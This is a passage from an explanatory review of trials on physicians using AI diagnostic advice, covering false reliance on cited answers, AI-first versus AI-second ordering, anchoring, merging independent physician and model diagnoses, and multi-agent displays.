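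Citations may also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% as they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

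The physicians also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused this difference, because physicians who already had doubts may have been more inclined to see support for another answer, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The result is still a reason not to treat a reference as proof that somebody has checked the advice.

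Giving physicians options instead of a recommendation may not make them more independent. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when the AI recommended one treatment, 47.9% when it gave two or three options to consider, 42.9% when it gave options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. Only the difference between recommending one treatment and giving options to avoid was statistically reliable.

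The recommended treatments were optimal only 31.8% of the time, so these physicians did much better than if they had followed every recommendation. When a recommendation was poor, many chose a better treatment close to it. This may not work for diagnosis, because a physician can give somewhat less fluid than the software recommends but can't choose a diagnosis halfway between reflux and gallstones.

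The best evidence for using an unranked list is still the trial in which GPs saw one before asking any questions. None of these experiments compared ranked and unranked versions of the same list while a physician took a history.

### Before or after the physician's own diagnosis

Early trials gave physicians a language model and let them decide when to use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases using ordinary reference material, with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about treatment and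 other management, but according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, they still did no better than the AI alone.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a fixed order of work would help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 US physicians to one of two orders. The AI-first group saw diagnoses and next steps from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The AI-second group answered first, using ordinary references. They then pasted their answers into the system, read its opinion and a comparison with their own, and could revise. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases.

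| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. Some of that group's gain may therefore come from taking a second look at the case, with or without AI. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the second look and fell in 8%.

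The three-point gap between the two orders was too small to distinguish from chance, since Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did reliably better, by 8.9 points. But GPT-4 did well on these cases, so physicians in that group could have scored higher by anchoring on its advice. To find out which order protects better against bad advice, researchers would have to plant the same errors in the AI's advice under both orders.

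Anchoring also affected the software. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The AI-second system received the physician's answers with the case, and its instructions to ignore them didn't fully work. This is easier to fix than anchoring in people, because a clinic can have the software give its opinion before it receives the physician's.

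Consulting the AI second also means the physician already has a diagnosis to defend. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students first diagnosed a written case and then saw an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. If the physician and the AI both diagnose reflux from the same burning pain, the second opinion will mostly make the physician more confident.

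A third possibility is to show the AI's suggestions during the history, as Cusacovich and colleagues did. Physicians who could see the suggestions had the correct diagnosis among their three final answers in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without them. Their first choice was correct in 57% of consultations, compared with 47.8%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the suggestions took about 35 seconds longer on average.

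The benefit was greatest in the hardest cases, while in the easiest ones physicians did slightly worse with the AI. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unaided physicians had often got wrong. If those physicians did badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard and show a gain with the AI even if the AI had no effect. The unaided physicians also couldn't look anything up. The paper lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

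Physicians in a hurry may rely more on the AI, whether they see its output before or after forming their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then made a final estimate. On average, they moved 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate. For example, a pathologist who first estimated that 20% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw the AI's estimate of 40%, would typically finish at about 30%. Splitting the difference is often sensible when two estimates are independent and about equally reliable. However, the pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimate under time stress, even though time stress doesn't make the AI more accurate.

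A clinic could try to combine the advantages of the different orders. The physician would read the facts and perhaps an unranked list before the visit, take their own history, and write down a diagnosis. The AI would show its ranked opinion only after that, while the patient was still there to answer another question. None of these trials tested this sequence, and a GP with 13 minutes might well skip writing down a diagnosis.

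### Merging two separate diagnoses

In Everett's trial, physicians gave the final answer after reading the AI's opinion. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) instead combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately, so neither could anchor on the other. The study took 2,133 cases and 40,762 physician answers from the Human Dx website and added answers from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

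Software first translated the diagnoses into standard medical terms, so that two names for the same disease would count as one. It then combined the ranked lists by weighted voting. One way to weight the votes is Barnett and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3 points to the first three choices. Suppose a physician lists reflux, gallstones and an ulcer, while a model lists gallstones, pancreatitis and reflux. Gallstones get 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 points and reflux gets 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33, so gallstones come first on the merged list.

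Combining one physician's diagnoses with one model's did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician, because people and models tend to miss different diagnoses. The models failed to list the right disease in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong disease first, so combining their answers seldom reinforced an error.

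The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. If models from five different companies share so many mistakes, agents running on a single model probably share even more. A physician's independent opinion may therefore help a multi-agent system more than another agent's would.

These models are now old, and adding a physician helped the best of them least, so the physician's contribution may shrink as models improve. But a physician in a clinic can examine the patient, which wasn't possible with the study's written cases. Zöller and colleagues caution that the site's selection of cases probably made the gains larger than they would be in practice. The researchers merged the answers afterwards, so they couldn't see whether physicians would accept a merged list that ranked their own diagnosis second.

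To use this method, a clinic would have to record the physician's diagnosis and the AI's separately, and share neither until both were complete. Giving physicians' diagnoses to a model can also work. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that models produced better lists of possible diagnoses after receiving the pooled diagnoses of several physicians. But a model that has received those diagnoses can no longer serve as an independent check on them.

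The clinic would also need a rule for disagreements. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting a second physician only when the first disagrees with the AI or isn't confident. That would save a lot of time, but it wouldn't catch cases where the physician and the AI both confidently choose reflux.

Separate opinions also need separately gathered evidence, which is harder to arrange at intake. Everyone in this study read the same finished case, so merging their opinions couldn't supply a fact the case left out. At intake, the physician would have to question the patient too, preferably before reading the chatbot's conclusions.

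### Several agents' opinions on one screen

A multi-agent system could show the physician each agent's view. Disagreement from one agent may lead the physician to reconsider, but if all three agree, the physician may mistake their answers for independent opinions when they come from the same model.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to several AI advisers, though not with physicians. The 348 participants, recruited online, read short profiles and made predictions, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then read advice from the AI advisers one at a time and made a final prediction. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

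Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused participants.

The advisers in this experiment were different simple prediction programs that the researchers had picked because their answers varied, so agreement among them was some evidence that they were right. Agreement among agents running on one model is weaker evidence, but it could look just as impressive. Physicians might be less swayed by agreement than these participants were, since they know more about disease than most people know about a stranger's income.

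The closest test with clinicians comes from psychiatry. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses data about patients' sleep, movement and phone use between visits. It assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems separately before combining the results, and it records disagreements and revisions. Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared its output with that of a single agent. They rated CHORAL higher for showing alternative interpretations, giving grounds to challenge its conclusions, and helping them tell what they could rely on from what they needed to check. It had no clear advantage for setting priorities or fitting into their work.

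These ratings suggest that a record of disagreement can be useful, but they don't show that the clinicians rejected more of the system's mistakes. No published trial appears to have compared physicians' responses to the same wrong diagnosis when it is shown as one opinion and when it is shown as the shared view of several agents. It is therefore unknown whether such a display corrects over-reliance or makes it worse.

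Until someone runs that trial, the advice of Zhu and colleagues seems reasonable. They recommend that physicians count a second agent's agreement as support only if that agent has gone back to the evidence and contributed something new. They also warn against trusting an agent more because of a label such as "radiologist" unless it reasons like a specialist.

The display also has to be short. One psychiatrist told Koh and colleagues that if the system showed everything at once, they probably wouldn't read it during a visit.
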